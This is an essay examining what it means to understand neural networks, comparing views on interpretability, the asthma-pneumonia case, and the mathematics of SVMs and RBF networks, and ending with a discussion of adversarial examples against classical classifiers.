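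People can understand a network to different degrees at different levels, so a single scale of understanding is misleading. A developer may know all of a network's arithmetic but only a hundredth of its learned algorithm, and it would be silly to average the two and say that she half understands the network. It is better to say which level is meant and how much of it people know.

How well someone needs to understand a learned algorithm depends on what the knowledge is for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that a rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while guaranteeing that it is safe may require a very precise one. The preprint's description of understanding best fits someone who only wants to reproduce the model's outputs, which takes the weights and no explanation.

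So the positive claims on each side are compatible. People understand the arithmetic, the recipe and the purpose, but not most of what a large network has learned to do with them. The preprint's abstract, however, describes claims that we do not know how networks work as "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". A researcher who makes such a claim about the learned algorithm is not denying anything the preprint lists as known, though it is fair to ask her which level she means. Amodei more or less specified the level by writing that the ignorance is "at a specific or precise level" and that people understand many systems, such as economies and snowflakes, in principle but not in detail.

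### Whether there is a middle level to describe

This view assumes that a trained network has a learned algorithm that somebody could in principle write down. Programmers started from such an algorithm when they built the chess engines, but training starts from random numbers, and gradient descent does not reward a network for being describable.

*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues by counting that we should not expect a generic setting of a network's weights to have a succinct algorithm. Here, a program has a succinct algorithm if a fixed procedure can rebuild it from a description of what it does, and that description is no longer than some limit, such as half the program's length. There are 2ⁿ programs of n bits but fewer than 2^(n/2 + 1) descriptions of up to n/2 bits, so fewer than one program in 2^(n/2 − 1) can have such a description. For programs of 100 bits, that is one in about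 560 trillion, and the fraction shrinks quickly as programs get longer.

But trained weights aren't generic. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. If every random choice in training had come from a known generator, and the generator's starting number had been recorded, that number and the training program would in principle be enough to recreate the weights exactly. Together they are much shorter than the weights, so the counting argument doesn't apply to AlphaZero's weights. However, this short description only specifies how to produce the weights. It doesn't show whether the network calculates or recognizes patterns, and a network with a short description can still have no algorithm that a person could understand.

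By contrast, Zakai argues that strong chess networks must have captured regularities in the game, because they are trained on far more games than they could memorize. This seems right, but it shows only that there are regularities to find, not that we could understand them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats the claim that we could as an unproven conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", whose weaker version holds that people can understand most of the important behavior of such systems. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which can't be translated into human terms even with effort. The paper argues that attempts to reverse-engineer networks depend on the conjecture, but it doesn't argue that the conjecture is true.

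Gyges suspects that this view is false in some cases. If a system were as optimized as possible, the only correct explanation of anything it did would be the whole system. Having the weights of such a network would still hardly amount to understanding it, because understanding something usually means being able to describe it more briefly. But if no shorter description exists, people have not failed to find one, and it would be a mistake to complain that they do not *yet* understand the learned algorithm.

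Most real cases probably lie in between. Ku and colleagues note that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels, and that some advocates of network models of the mind doubt whether many aspects of human behavior have a functional explanation. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that knowing which system of rules a network approximates helps to explain its behavior, even if the network doesn't reproduce the rules perfectly. For example, "It looks three turns ahead" could be true of a chess network in only nineteen out of twenty positions and still be useful to an opponent.

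### How large the gap is

People understand some of what networks have learned, so "we do not understand" is false if it means that they understand nothing. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million "features" in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Features are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic has found at most about 3% of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and a list of concepts does not by itself explain how the model uses them.

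Keller and Eisenmann describe an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the individual units of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. The explanations matched the behavior of more than 1,000 units well but failed for the vast majority. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between explaining one behavior in the smallest version of GPT-2 and explaining reasoning or deception in the largest current systems. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field still relies more on human judgment than on compact mathematical principles.

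The statement that the learned algorithm is not understood seems fair for large models, in the sense that someone who knows 300 words of Hungarian can truthfully say she doesn't understand Hungarian. It is misleading for small networks like the password filter, and for the particular behaviors that researchers have worked out in larger ones. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, put it more carefully at a summit in Geneva in 2024, saying that "we certainly have not solved interpretability" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025).

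Saying that the learned algorithm is not understood does not commit anyone to mysterianism, the view that it can never be understood. Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. Gyges is closer to mysterianism because he predicts that some future systems will be impossible to explain, but he attributes this to their size and efficiency, which he does not consider mysterious.

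## The view that understanding does not need an interpretable model

Lillicrap and Kording argue that people can understand the recipe that produces a network without understanding the algorithm the network learns. Sullivan argues the same about the part of the world that the network models.

### A hundred lines of code

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a researcher can define a network that learns to recognize objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. People understand those lines and teach students to understand them. Anyone can inspect all of the trained network's millions of weights, but Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to grasp how the network tells a cat from a dog. They advise neuroscientists to likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

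Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding test for understanding a trained network. A useful description, at a level between the network's weights and its training recipe, would let a programmer write a strong Go player or image classifier without any training. The password network passes this test because somebody worked out its nine numbers by hand. They knew of no such description for a network that plays Go.

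Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such networks have an interpretable model because they doubt that the networks can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short way to work out how good a Go position is. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably likely Go games at about 10^1600, from 800 moves with 100 options each. A hint that rules out half of those games lowers the exponent by only 0.3. They think that good play depends on a huge number of rules, and that any short list leaves out many that would improve a player's game. People have long tried to distill Go into instructional books, mostly without success.

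A game that can be played in a vast number of ways can still have a simple winning strategy, so the number of possible games of Go doesn't show that Go can't be compressed. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With 6,050 counters, the game can go in more than 10^1600 ways. But the player who starts can always win by taking two counters and then leaving a multiple of four after every turn. If Go can't be compressed, it is because it has no pattern like this, and the only evidence that it has none is that nobody has found one.

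Lillicrap and Kording have a better argument, which is that much of what people know about the world doesn't follow from any principle and has to be learned one fact at a time. Most adults know, for example, that balloons come in rubber and foil, that children and clowns carry them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. People can recognize roughly 30,000 categories of object and know things about each, so a network that matched them would have to store a comparable amount. When researchers tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, they could not easily get below about 100,000 parameters, and people couldn't interpret the smaller networks either.

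### Whether understanding has to be compact

The conclusion that nobody can understand such a network depends on the premise that meaningful understanding requires a compact description. Lillicrap and Kording say that compactness feels necessary to them as practitioners and has been necessary so far, but that people might find ways to reason about systems that aren't compact.

A compact description is not sufficient for understanding. A short description of how to produce AlphaZero's weights, for example, need not show how the network chooses a move. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) criticize a similar confusion among researchers who use computers to find equations in data. One popular method looks for an equation with few terms, and its users tend to call the result interpretable because it is short. Rowan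 and Doostan argue that understanding the mechanism behind the equation is what matters, and that having few terms is sometimes a drawback. A single term such as 12v^1.4 might fit the resistance on a bicycle at speed v about as well as two separate terms for the tires and the air, but only the longer equation shows where the resistance comes from.

A compact description doesn't seem necessary either. If the 10,000 weights in the large spam filter follow no pattern, the printed list is the shortest description of them. A reader can still look up any word, see how much it counts, and work out what would happen if the sender deleted it. She understands the filter one entry at a time, without ever having all of it in mind. Most people know their own city in much the same way, which weakens the objection that she doesn't understand the filter as a whole. A deep network with the same number of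 weights is harder to understand, because the effect of each weight depends on many others.

The argument also covers only descriptions that someone could use to play Go or recognize a balloon. Such a description of a network that recognizes balloons has to include the facts about balloons, but an account of how the network uses those facts may not have to. Similarly, one sentence can explain how to look something up in an encyclopedia that can't be reduced to a page. Networks may not separate facts from procedure so neatly, but Lillicrap and Kording show at most that nobody can write down briefly everything a network has learned. People might still be able to describe its learned algorithm. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, and suggest that researchers might also look for a proof that this is impossible.

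Lillicrap and Kording are right that understanding the recipe for training a network is useful. Someone who has only the weights of a finished network can do little with it except the task it already does, whereas someone with the recipe can change it and train a network for another task. Researchers also learn to diagnose training, for example by looking at histograms of the units' activity to see whether learning has stalled, and then adjusting the learning rate. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that this practical knowledge of the learning process does not lead to an understanding of what the trained network computes.

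### Learning about the world from an opaque model

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan asks whether scientists can use a model they don't understand to understand a phenomenon. She starts with a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know whether individual preferences alone could segregate neighborhoods, without institutional racism. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbors are of the other kind, and this repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule allows a coin to stay where it is in the minority.

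Nobody knows beforehand where each coin will end up, and someone who followed every move of one coin would learn nothing more about segregation. It also makes no difference whether a person or a computer moves the coins. At first there was no evidence that real people move house for this reason, and researchers found only limited evidence many years later. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" because it leaves the link between the model and the phenomenon uncertain. In her view, link uncertainty, not opacity, is mainly what prevents people from understanding a phenomenon with a model. Until they reduce it, the model provides only a "how-possibly" explanation, which describes one way the phenomenon could come about.

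Sullivan supports this by comparing three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of skin lesions, and its developers claimed it identified melanoma better than dermatologists. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is a guide to whether it is cancerous. Because this evidence strongly links what the network classifies to the disease, Sullivan thinks the network can help doctors understand and explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Its developers trained it mostly on white skin, so it is unreliable on other skin, but she treats this only as a limit on how far the understanding extends.

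The link is weaker for Deep Patient, which predicts illness from medical records. Its developers trained it on more than 700,000 patients and tested its predictions of 78 medical problems on about 76,000 of them. The model improved accuracy by 15%, but it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The developers suspected that this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine checkups, so the number of tests in a patient's record was of little use for predicting it. If so, the model's predictions of other diseases probably rely in part on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests.

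Sullivan's example of a very weak link is a network that classifies people as gay or straight from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it picked out the gay man from a pair 91% of the time and the gay woman 83% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. Its developers, Wang and Kosinski, took this as support for the theory that hormones in the womb influence sexual orientation, since the theory predicts differences in facial features. But they also noted that the network used grooming and the conventions of dating pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. All the people in the pictures were white Americans who were open about their orientation. Sullivan concludes that the network gives no understanding of why sexual orientations differ, however accurate it is.

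These cases are good evidence that the link matters. But all three networks are equally opaque, so the cases are not evidence that opacity doesn't matter. Similarly, a gardener who plants three seedlings in the same soil and waters them differently may learn that water matters, but she can't conclude that soil doesn't.

### How much one needs to know about the model

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart repeats an objection to Sullivan's argument that he had made earlier with Räz. Her examples, they say, do not include "how-actually" explanations, which identify what really brought a phenomenon about. The skin network can improve people's knowledge of which moles tend to be cancerous, and Beisbart counts this as a kind of understanding. But to understand *why* something happened, a person needs an explanation, a good reason to accept it, and the ability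 to reason with it. Scientists who have only trained and run a network usually can't tell whether it contains an explanation at all.

One of Beisbart's examples is a set of networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their developers used hardly any meteorology to build them. A scientist can say only that today's weather leads to tomorrow's in whatever way the network's function maps one to the other. A conventional simulation may be just as hard to follow step by step, but its programmers put the equations of fluid motion into it, so they know which laws the forecast depends on. Beisbart therefore thinks the problem is that people lack a higher-level description of what the network does in terms of the weather, not that it takes too many steps. Such a description is close to what the learned algorithm would provide.

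Researchers do sometimes find a law of nature in a network. In another of Beisbart's examples, a group trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls the result "explanation in, explanation out", because the group had built Newton's second and third laws into the network beforehand.

He accepts that scientists can learn about causes by experimenting on a model they can't interpret. In a study of global warming, researchers trained a model on temperatures and on the factors that warm or cool the planet, then ran it with and without human influence. It reproduced the observed warming only with human influence. The researchers didn't need to know how the model worked, but they did need to know that it tracked the real relationships and that the data left out no important cause. Otherwise, they could mistake a factor that merely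 accompanies the true cause for the cause itself.

In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to two other critics, Sullivan (2022) moves closer to Beisbart by conceding that the central question is how to reduce link uncertainty and which aspects of a model people need to know about to do so. This is sensible, but it means that the link and the model's inner workings aren't entirely separate. Suppose doctors had put a ruler next to most of the cancerous moles they photographed. The skin network might then be detecting rulers, and testing it on more photographs from the same doctors would not reveal this. Someone could find out by examining the network, or by covering the rulers and running it again. Either way, they would learn both how well the model is linked to cancer and what its outputs depend on.

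In other cases, independent checks on a model's results may be enough. Doboszewski and Elder discuss how astronomers turn sparse radio signals into images of black holes, when many different images would fit the same signals. They argue that astronomers can rely on an opaque network for this if they can check its results independently with other methods, and that there is then little need to make the network interpretable. The network in this example is more or less part of the telescope. It can help people see what a black hole looks like, but they need physics to explain why it looks that way.

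### A readable rule about asthma

A readable model can also mislead people about its subject. The pneumonia study that Lipton mentions dates from the mid-1990s. According to Caruana (2017), it aimed to separate low-risk patients, who could take antibiotics at home, from high-risk patients, who belonged in the hospital. The researchers compared several methods, one of which produced rules that people could read, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk.

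The pattern in the data was real, and it arose because asthmatics received aggressive treatment, often in intensive care, and tended to seek help sooner. Suppose that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if they stayed at home, against 10% of other patients, and that intensive care reduces the asthmatics' figure to 5%. The hospital's records would then show asthmatics dying half as often as other patients, and any model that fitted the records well would predict a lower risk for them. If doctors followed the model and sent 1,000 asthmatics home, 200 would die instead of 50.

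The rule is fully transparent, since it is one line long and every word in it is clear. But it doesn't mention intensive care, so someone had to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to recognize the problem.

Readability did help people find the error. The neural networks were the most accurate method in the study, and Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) quotes Caruana and his colleagues as saying that the networks had certainly learned the same pattern. Nobody could see the pattern in them. The team decided that the networks weren't safe to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

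This case supports Sullivan better than her own three networks do, because here the opacity varies while the link stays the same. If Caruana is right, the readable rule and the unreadable networks contained the same mistake about asthma, so being readable didn't make the rule a better account of pneumonia. But it did make the mistake much easier to find, and someone deciding whether to use a model on patients needs to be able to find such mistakes.

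Researchers later applied a more transparent method to the same data. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the new model was as accurate as the best of the old networks, and it made visible both the asthma pattern and others that nobody had been looking for. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) lists among them a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease, and adds that sudden jumps at round numbers almost always come from human decisions or policies.

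Caruana considers the model a good one for health insurers, although it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. The records show how patients do under the usual care, which is what an insurer wants to know, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home wants to know what will happen without that care. Sullivan similarly says the pneumonia network found a real link in the data but did not represent what the medical researchers were interested in. A model can therefore have a strong link to one question and a weak link to another, and reading the model won't show which question a user has in mind.

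### Labels and what they stand for

The asthma rule is easy to read partly because "asthma" is an ordinary word. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth argues that labels like this are much of the reason people consider some models interpretable. His example is a well-known type of causal model. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The mathematics doesn't depend on the words that make this model look easy to understand. One could replace them with random strings, or use the same diagram for the effects of room temperature and exercise on sleep.

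For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. To find out whether a unit in a neural network detects trees, researchers have to investigate what makes it respond. He claims that a variable labeled "tree" in a probability model needs the same investigation, because somebody could have put that label on a variable that doesn't track trees. He suggests that we may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, because its unlabeled units at least make our ignorance obvious.

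A long reply to the post agrees with its main point but objects, as it says several other readers had, that the title is too strong. If a probability model solves a problem with five unlabeled parameters and a network needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the network less interpretable, but people can't interpret either if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. The reply suggests that the post should have distinguished today's small probability models from scaled-up versions that infer billions of nodes from data.

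This objection seems right, and the sprinkler model illustrates it. There are only 120 ways to assign its five names to its five nodes, and a few months of weather records would probably rule out most of them. Wentworth also overlooks where labels come from. If the values of the variable "rain" come from a rain gauge, the label is based on how somebody measured it, and anyone can check the gauge. Likewise, the label "free" in the spam filter is reliable because the program looks for that word. His argument works best for variables that a program learns during training, in either a probability model or a neural network, because they have no such measurement behind them.

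Even when the labels are reliable, someone may know what every variable in a model stands for without knowing whether one causes another, or whether both depend on something that nobody recorded. The patients recorded as asthmatic in the pneumonia data presumably did have asthma, but the rule still gave a false impression of what asthma does.

### What each argument reaches

Of the five things a person might understand, Lillicrap and Kording's argument supports a claim to understand the recipe and to have some practical knowledge of the learning process. Sullivan's argument supports a claim to understand the phenomenon, provided there is independent evidence linking the model to it. Beisbart adds the qualification that knowing which things occur together is not yet knowing why they do. The asthma rule gives a reader the reason for a single output but not an understanding of the phenomenon.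 Wentworth's argument concerns the learned algorithm, and it reduces what people can claim to understand about labeled models.

None of them provides the algorithm that a large network has learned or the reason for one of its outputs. If such a network rates a patient as low-risk, she could know the hundred lines of code that produced the network, and have excellent evidence that its ratings are right on average, and still have no idea why it gave her that rating.

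## How far support vector machines and radial basis function networks could be predicted

An SVM could have given the patient the same rating. If Raschka is right that a neural network is no more of a black box than a kernel SVM, she would have understood the SVM's rating no better. Whether he is right depends on what people could say about an SVM's output without running it. Much of that follows from the formula for the SVM's score, which follows from how people train it.

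### From the widest margin to a weighted sum

Suppose each training example xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, as in the spam filter. The sign of the score determines the class. If one flat boundary separates the two classes, many others usually do too, and an SVM uses the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples.

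Scale w and b so that the nearest examples score exactly +1 and −1. The distance from the boundary to those examples is then 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). So the widest gap goes with the smallest ‖w‖, and training means solving this problem:

minimize ½‖w‖², subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example

The standard method gives each constraint a multiplier aᵢ ≥ 0, a sort of price for breaking it, and looks for the point where the following expression is flat in w and b:

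½‖w‖² − Σ aᵢ[yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1]

Setting the derivative for w to zero gives w = Σ aᵢyᵢxᵢ, and setting the derivative for b to zero gives Σ aᵢyᵢ = 0. With that w, the score becomes Σ aᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b. The training examples now appear only in the products xᵢ·x, which are a crude measure of how similar each example is to the new input. One can put a better measure, the kernel k, in their place:

f(x) = Σ aᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b

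Using a kernel has the same effect as mapping the inputs into a space with more dimensions and finding the widest gap there. A flat boundary in that space can be curved in the original input space. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−g‖x − x′‖²), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its space has infinitely many dimensions, as *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) explains, so nobody can write out the weight vector w, but the formula doesn't require it because it uses only the kernel and the stored examples.

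Most of those examples usually have no effect on the trained machine. At the solution, aᵢ[yᵢf(xᵢ) − 1] = 0 for every i, so aᵢ is zero unless the example lies exactly on the edge of the gap. The examples with aᵢ above zero are the support vectors. One could delete all the others, train again and get the same machine. In *Support vector networks*, Cortes and Vapnik extended the method to data that no boundary separates without errors. Training then adds a penalty of C for each unit by which an example breaks its constraint, and no aᵢ can exceed C.

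The training problem is convex, which means the function to minimize is shaped like a bowl and every point between two permitted solutions is also permitted. Any local minimum is therefore also a global minimum, so it doesn't matter where the search starts. Two people with the same data, kernel and settings will get the same f, up to rounding.

The password network shows why networks lack this property. In a bowl, a point halfway between two equally good solutions can't be worse than they are. Swapping the network's hidden units A and B, along with their output weights, doesn't change what it computes, so the original and swapped weights are equally good. But halfway between them, the two hidden units are identical and both output weights are zero, the average of 1 and −1. The output then doesn't depend on the message, so the network never detects spam.

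People still have to choose g and C, mostly by trying several values on held-back examples. Convexity guarantees a unique answer for each choice, but it isn't enough to predict that answer.

### The same formula with other centres

An RBF network computes

f(x) = Σ cⱼ exp(−g‖x − mⱼ‖²) + b

This formula is the same as a Gaussian SVM's, with centres mⱼ in place of the support vectors and weights cⱼ in place of aᵢyᵢ. Schölkopf, Sung and colleagues (1996), in *Comparing Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernels to Radial Basis Function Classifiers*, describe RBF networks as a special case of the SVM. SVM training sets the centres, weights and threshold automatically.

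The classical method builds an RBF network in separate steps. The designer groups the training inputs into clusters, puts a centre in the middle of each and then fits the weights. If the loss is the squared error and the centres are fixed, fitting the weights is again a convex problem, so any minimum is a global one. But common clustering methods start from a random guess and can find different clusters each time, so two RBF networks trained on the same data may differ. Their centres also lie where the data are dense, while an SVM's support vectors lie near the boundary between classes or on the wrong side of it. On handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, Schölkopf and colleagues found the SVM the most accurate, with a hybrid of the two approaches second.

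Any property that follows from the formula alone therefore holds for both kinds of model. Training an SVM gives the same result whatever the random start, but training an RBF network does so only once its centres have been chosen.

### Four points and one sentence

The password problem, in which spam contains exactly one of two words, is a version of the classic exclusive-or task. Its four cases are the corners of a square, where (0,0) and (1,1) are negative and (0,1) and (1,0) are positive. This example uses a Gaussian kernel with g = 1.

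Neighboring corners are at distance 1, so their similarity is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Opposite corners are at squared distance 2, with a similarity of e⁻², about 0.14. The task is symmetrical, so all four multipliers have the same value a, and b = 0. All four points must lie on the edge of the gap, which gives

a(1 + e⁻² − 2e⁻¹) = 1

and hence a ≈ 2.50.

Now score a new point, (0, 0.6).

| Support vector | Label | Similarity to (0, 0.6) | Contribution |
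|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | + | 0.852 | +2.13 |
| (1,0) | + | 0.257 | +0.64 |
| (0,0) | − | 0.698 | −1.75 |
| (1,1) | − | 0.313 | −0.78 |

The total is about 0.24, so the machine classifies the point as positive. This would be hard to guess from the list of support vectors, because the point is only slightly nearer to (0,1) than to (0,0), and the other two corners contribute terms of opposite sign.

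But this machine has a shorter description. Let u(t) = exp(−t²) − exp(−(t − 1)²). Multiplying out shows that

f(x₁, x₂) = −a · u(x₁) · u(x₂)

and u(t) is positive when t is below one half and negative when t is above it. So f is positive when exactly one coordinate exceeds one half. Someone who knows this sentence can classify (0.3, 0.9) or (0.7, 0.8) at a glance, without a single exponential. It stays true for every value of g, because g changes the size of u but not its sign.

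The sentence is a learned algorithm in the full sense, and people can find it because the four support vectors form a perfect grid. If we add a fifth training example at (0.5, 2), labeled positive, the old machine scores it 0. This is short of the required 1, so the new machine must include it as a support vector. The sum then no longer factorises, the boundary shifts away from the halves, and the sentence needs an exception around the new point.

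Suppose a support vector machine has to tell two handwritten digits apart in images of 28 by 28 pixels, so that every input has 784 coordinates, and training keeps 5,000 support vectors. The model still multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the results, but computing the distances alone now takes 3.92 million subtractions per output. The clerk who did 150 additions in a quarter of an hour would need about nine months without a break. There is also no reason to expect that a sentence like the one about halves could describe the model, since 5,000 irregularly placed examples may amount to a rule with thousands of exceptions.

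So a person can't make a point prediction for such an SVM on an ordinary digit, any more than for a neural network. The claim that classical models were just as unpredictable is correct in this respect.

### What the formula settles in advance

The formula does rule out many scores for inputs far from the support vectors. If an input is at least a distance r from every support vector, then every similarity is at most exp(−gr²), and the score differs from b by at most exp(−gr²) times the sum of the multipliers. For the exclusive-or machine, that sum is about 10, so at a distance of 3 the score is within 0.0013 of zero. Anyone can predict this for a point on any side of the square without testing it.

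An SVM with b = 0.3 still classes every sufficiently distant input as positive, because the score there is close to b and has the same sign. The guarantee therefore helps only someone who checks the size of the score and treats a small one as "don't know".

Inputs that are close together also get similar scores. In the space where the boundary is flat, the squared distance between two inputs is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′), and the first two terms are 1 for a Gaussian kernel. Since the score is a weighted sum in that space, it follows that

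|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ √(2 − 2k(x, x′))

Nobody can write out w, but its length is easy to compute from the kernel and is about 3.16 here. Moving an input by 0.1 therefore changes its score by at most 0.45. The training points score 1 or −1, so no point within 0.22 of a corner can get the wrong class. This bound is conservative, because the real boundary is 0.5 away.

The bound becomes much less useful in 784 dimensions. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and each changes by 0.25, the image moves a distance of 0.25 × √784 = 7, although a person may see only a light gray haze. Even with a broad kernel, g = 0.01, the bound allows the score to change by up to 0.88‖w‖, which is always enough to turn a score of 1 negative.

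### Far from the data

Many modern networks use ReLU units, which output zero unless their sum is positive. One such network solves exclusive-or with A = max(0, x₁ + x₂), B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the score 2A − 4B − 1. It gives exactly the same scores as the SVM at the four corners. At (10, 0), far from any training example, the SVM's score is about 10⁻³⁵, which is effectively zero. The network's score there is −17, which the logistic function converts to odds of about 24 million to one that the point is negative.

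This happens in ReLU networks generally. As with the parole formulas, each weighted sum holds only within one region of the inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that almost any input, as it is scaled up, eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the class scores grow in proportion to the distance, and the probability of one class approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in such a region.

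For RBF networks, they prove the opposite and say how far is far enough. Let K be the number of classes and α the largest total difference between two classes' weights. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest centre is at least

(1/g) · log(α / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, α = 100, g = 1 and ε = 0.01, the network gives every class a probability between 9% and 11% once the distance exceeds about 2.64.

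Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values are bounded, so their theorem about ReLU networks doesn't apply directly to images. They still found noise images that ordinary networks classified with high confidence.

These two theorems let people predict how ReLU networks behave on extreme inputs about as well as they can for RBF networks. Anyone who has read the theorem about ReLU networks can predict that a network will be overconfident about a sufficiently extreme input, and anyone with the weights can work out which class it will favor. ReLU networks behave worse on these inputs, but that doesn't show that people understand them less. Designers can also change this behavior. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class stops the confidence in the original classes from growing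 without limit.

The RBF result gives a distance that one can calculate from the centres and weights, whereas the ReLU theorem proves only that some distance exists.

### Calling an SVM a black box

People can't readily understand a trained SVM by reading it, so researchers have developed many methods for extracting readable rules from one. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) covers these methods alongside those for neural networks and calls both kinds of model black boxes. Some SVM specialists also called SVMs black boxes, and argued that technical analysis of a fitted model can't give a meaningful interpretation without knowledge of the field it comes from.

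A common approach is to train a small, readable model to imitate the SVM, using the SVM's outputs as training labels. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) uses the term "fidelity" for how closely the small model matches the original. Other methods rely on properties specific to SVMs. According to *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* (2019), some build rules from the support vectors alone, while others also use the decision boundary or the training data.

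*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives this example of a rule extracted for classifying tumors: if cell size is at most 3, bare nuclei at most 1 and normal nucleoli at most 7, the mass is benign. A rule like this is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Two boxes reproduce the exclusive-or machine perfectly, because its boundary runs along the halfway line of each input. Matching a curved boundary takes many boxes, or fewer boxes and some mistakes. One method uses ellipsoids, which follow curves better, but its rules take the form "if AX₁² + BX₂² + CX₁X₂ + DX₁ + EX₂ + F ≤ G", which is hard enough to interpret that a doctor might reasonably prefer the SVM.

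In the rule-extraction literature, "black box" refers to a lack of interpretability. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction*, for example, uses the term for a complex model whose predictions a person can't easily follow. Someone could know exactly how an SVM came to have its weights and still find its predictions hard to follow. These papers are therefore good evidence that trained SVMs were hard to interpret, but they don't show that anyone thought SVMs were poorly understood in other ways.

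In a 2011 blog post in *Machine Learning*, Braun wrote that an SVM in no way "understands" its data and only combines millions of low-level features into accurate predictions. He likened the "mind" of such methods to a calculator. As evidence, he noted that the best systems for recognizing objects in photographs reached 88% average precision on airplanes but 44% on bottles. He suspected that better results on hard categories would require some understanding of how the world looks in two dimensions.

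Braun's complaint is about what the machine lacks. He doesn't say that people fail to understand SVMs, and his comparison of SVMs to calculators suggests that people understand them well. He was less sure about neural networks, where he thought it unclear whether training produces meaningful internal representations.

### Attacks on classical models

SVMs also fail in ways that surprise their users. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) trained classifiers to detect malicious PDF files by counting about 100 keywords in each file. They then tried to evade the classifiers only by adding keywords, because it is easy to add an object to a PDF but hard to remove one without breaking the file.

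Biggio and colleagues worked out which change would lower the classifier's score fastest, made a small change in that direction and repeated. With a linear SVM, the direction is the same everywhere, so the attacker keeps adding the keyword whose weight lowers the score most until it reaches its limit, then moves to the next. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade detection. SVMs with a Gaussian kernel were harder to evade. Neural networks seemed harder still, but mostly because their scores were so flat in places that the search had no direction to follow. When the search was also steered towards files that resembled harmless ones, it worked much better against both Gaussian SVMs and neural networks.

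The attackers could train a substitute classifier on 100 files labelled by the real one and attack the substitute instead, with only slightly less success.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why such attacks work even on the simplest models. Suppose a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average magnitude of 0.05 and shifts of 0.25, the score changes by 9.8. The paper's logistic regression model distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and shifts of this size raised the error rate to 99%.

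Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that people understand logistic regression. It failed almost completely on these altered inputs, which researchers call adversarial examples, and anyone could have derived the failure from its weights by hand. So the existence of adversarial examples isn't evidence that people don't understand a model.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same attack on other classifiers of handwritten digits. They also tested models on pure random noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above one half.

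| Model | Errors on altered digits | Average confidence in those errors | Errors on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (logistic regression for several classes) | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% |
| Maxout network (a deep network) | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

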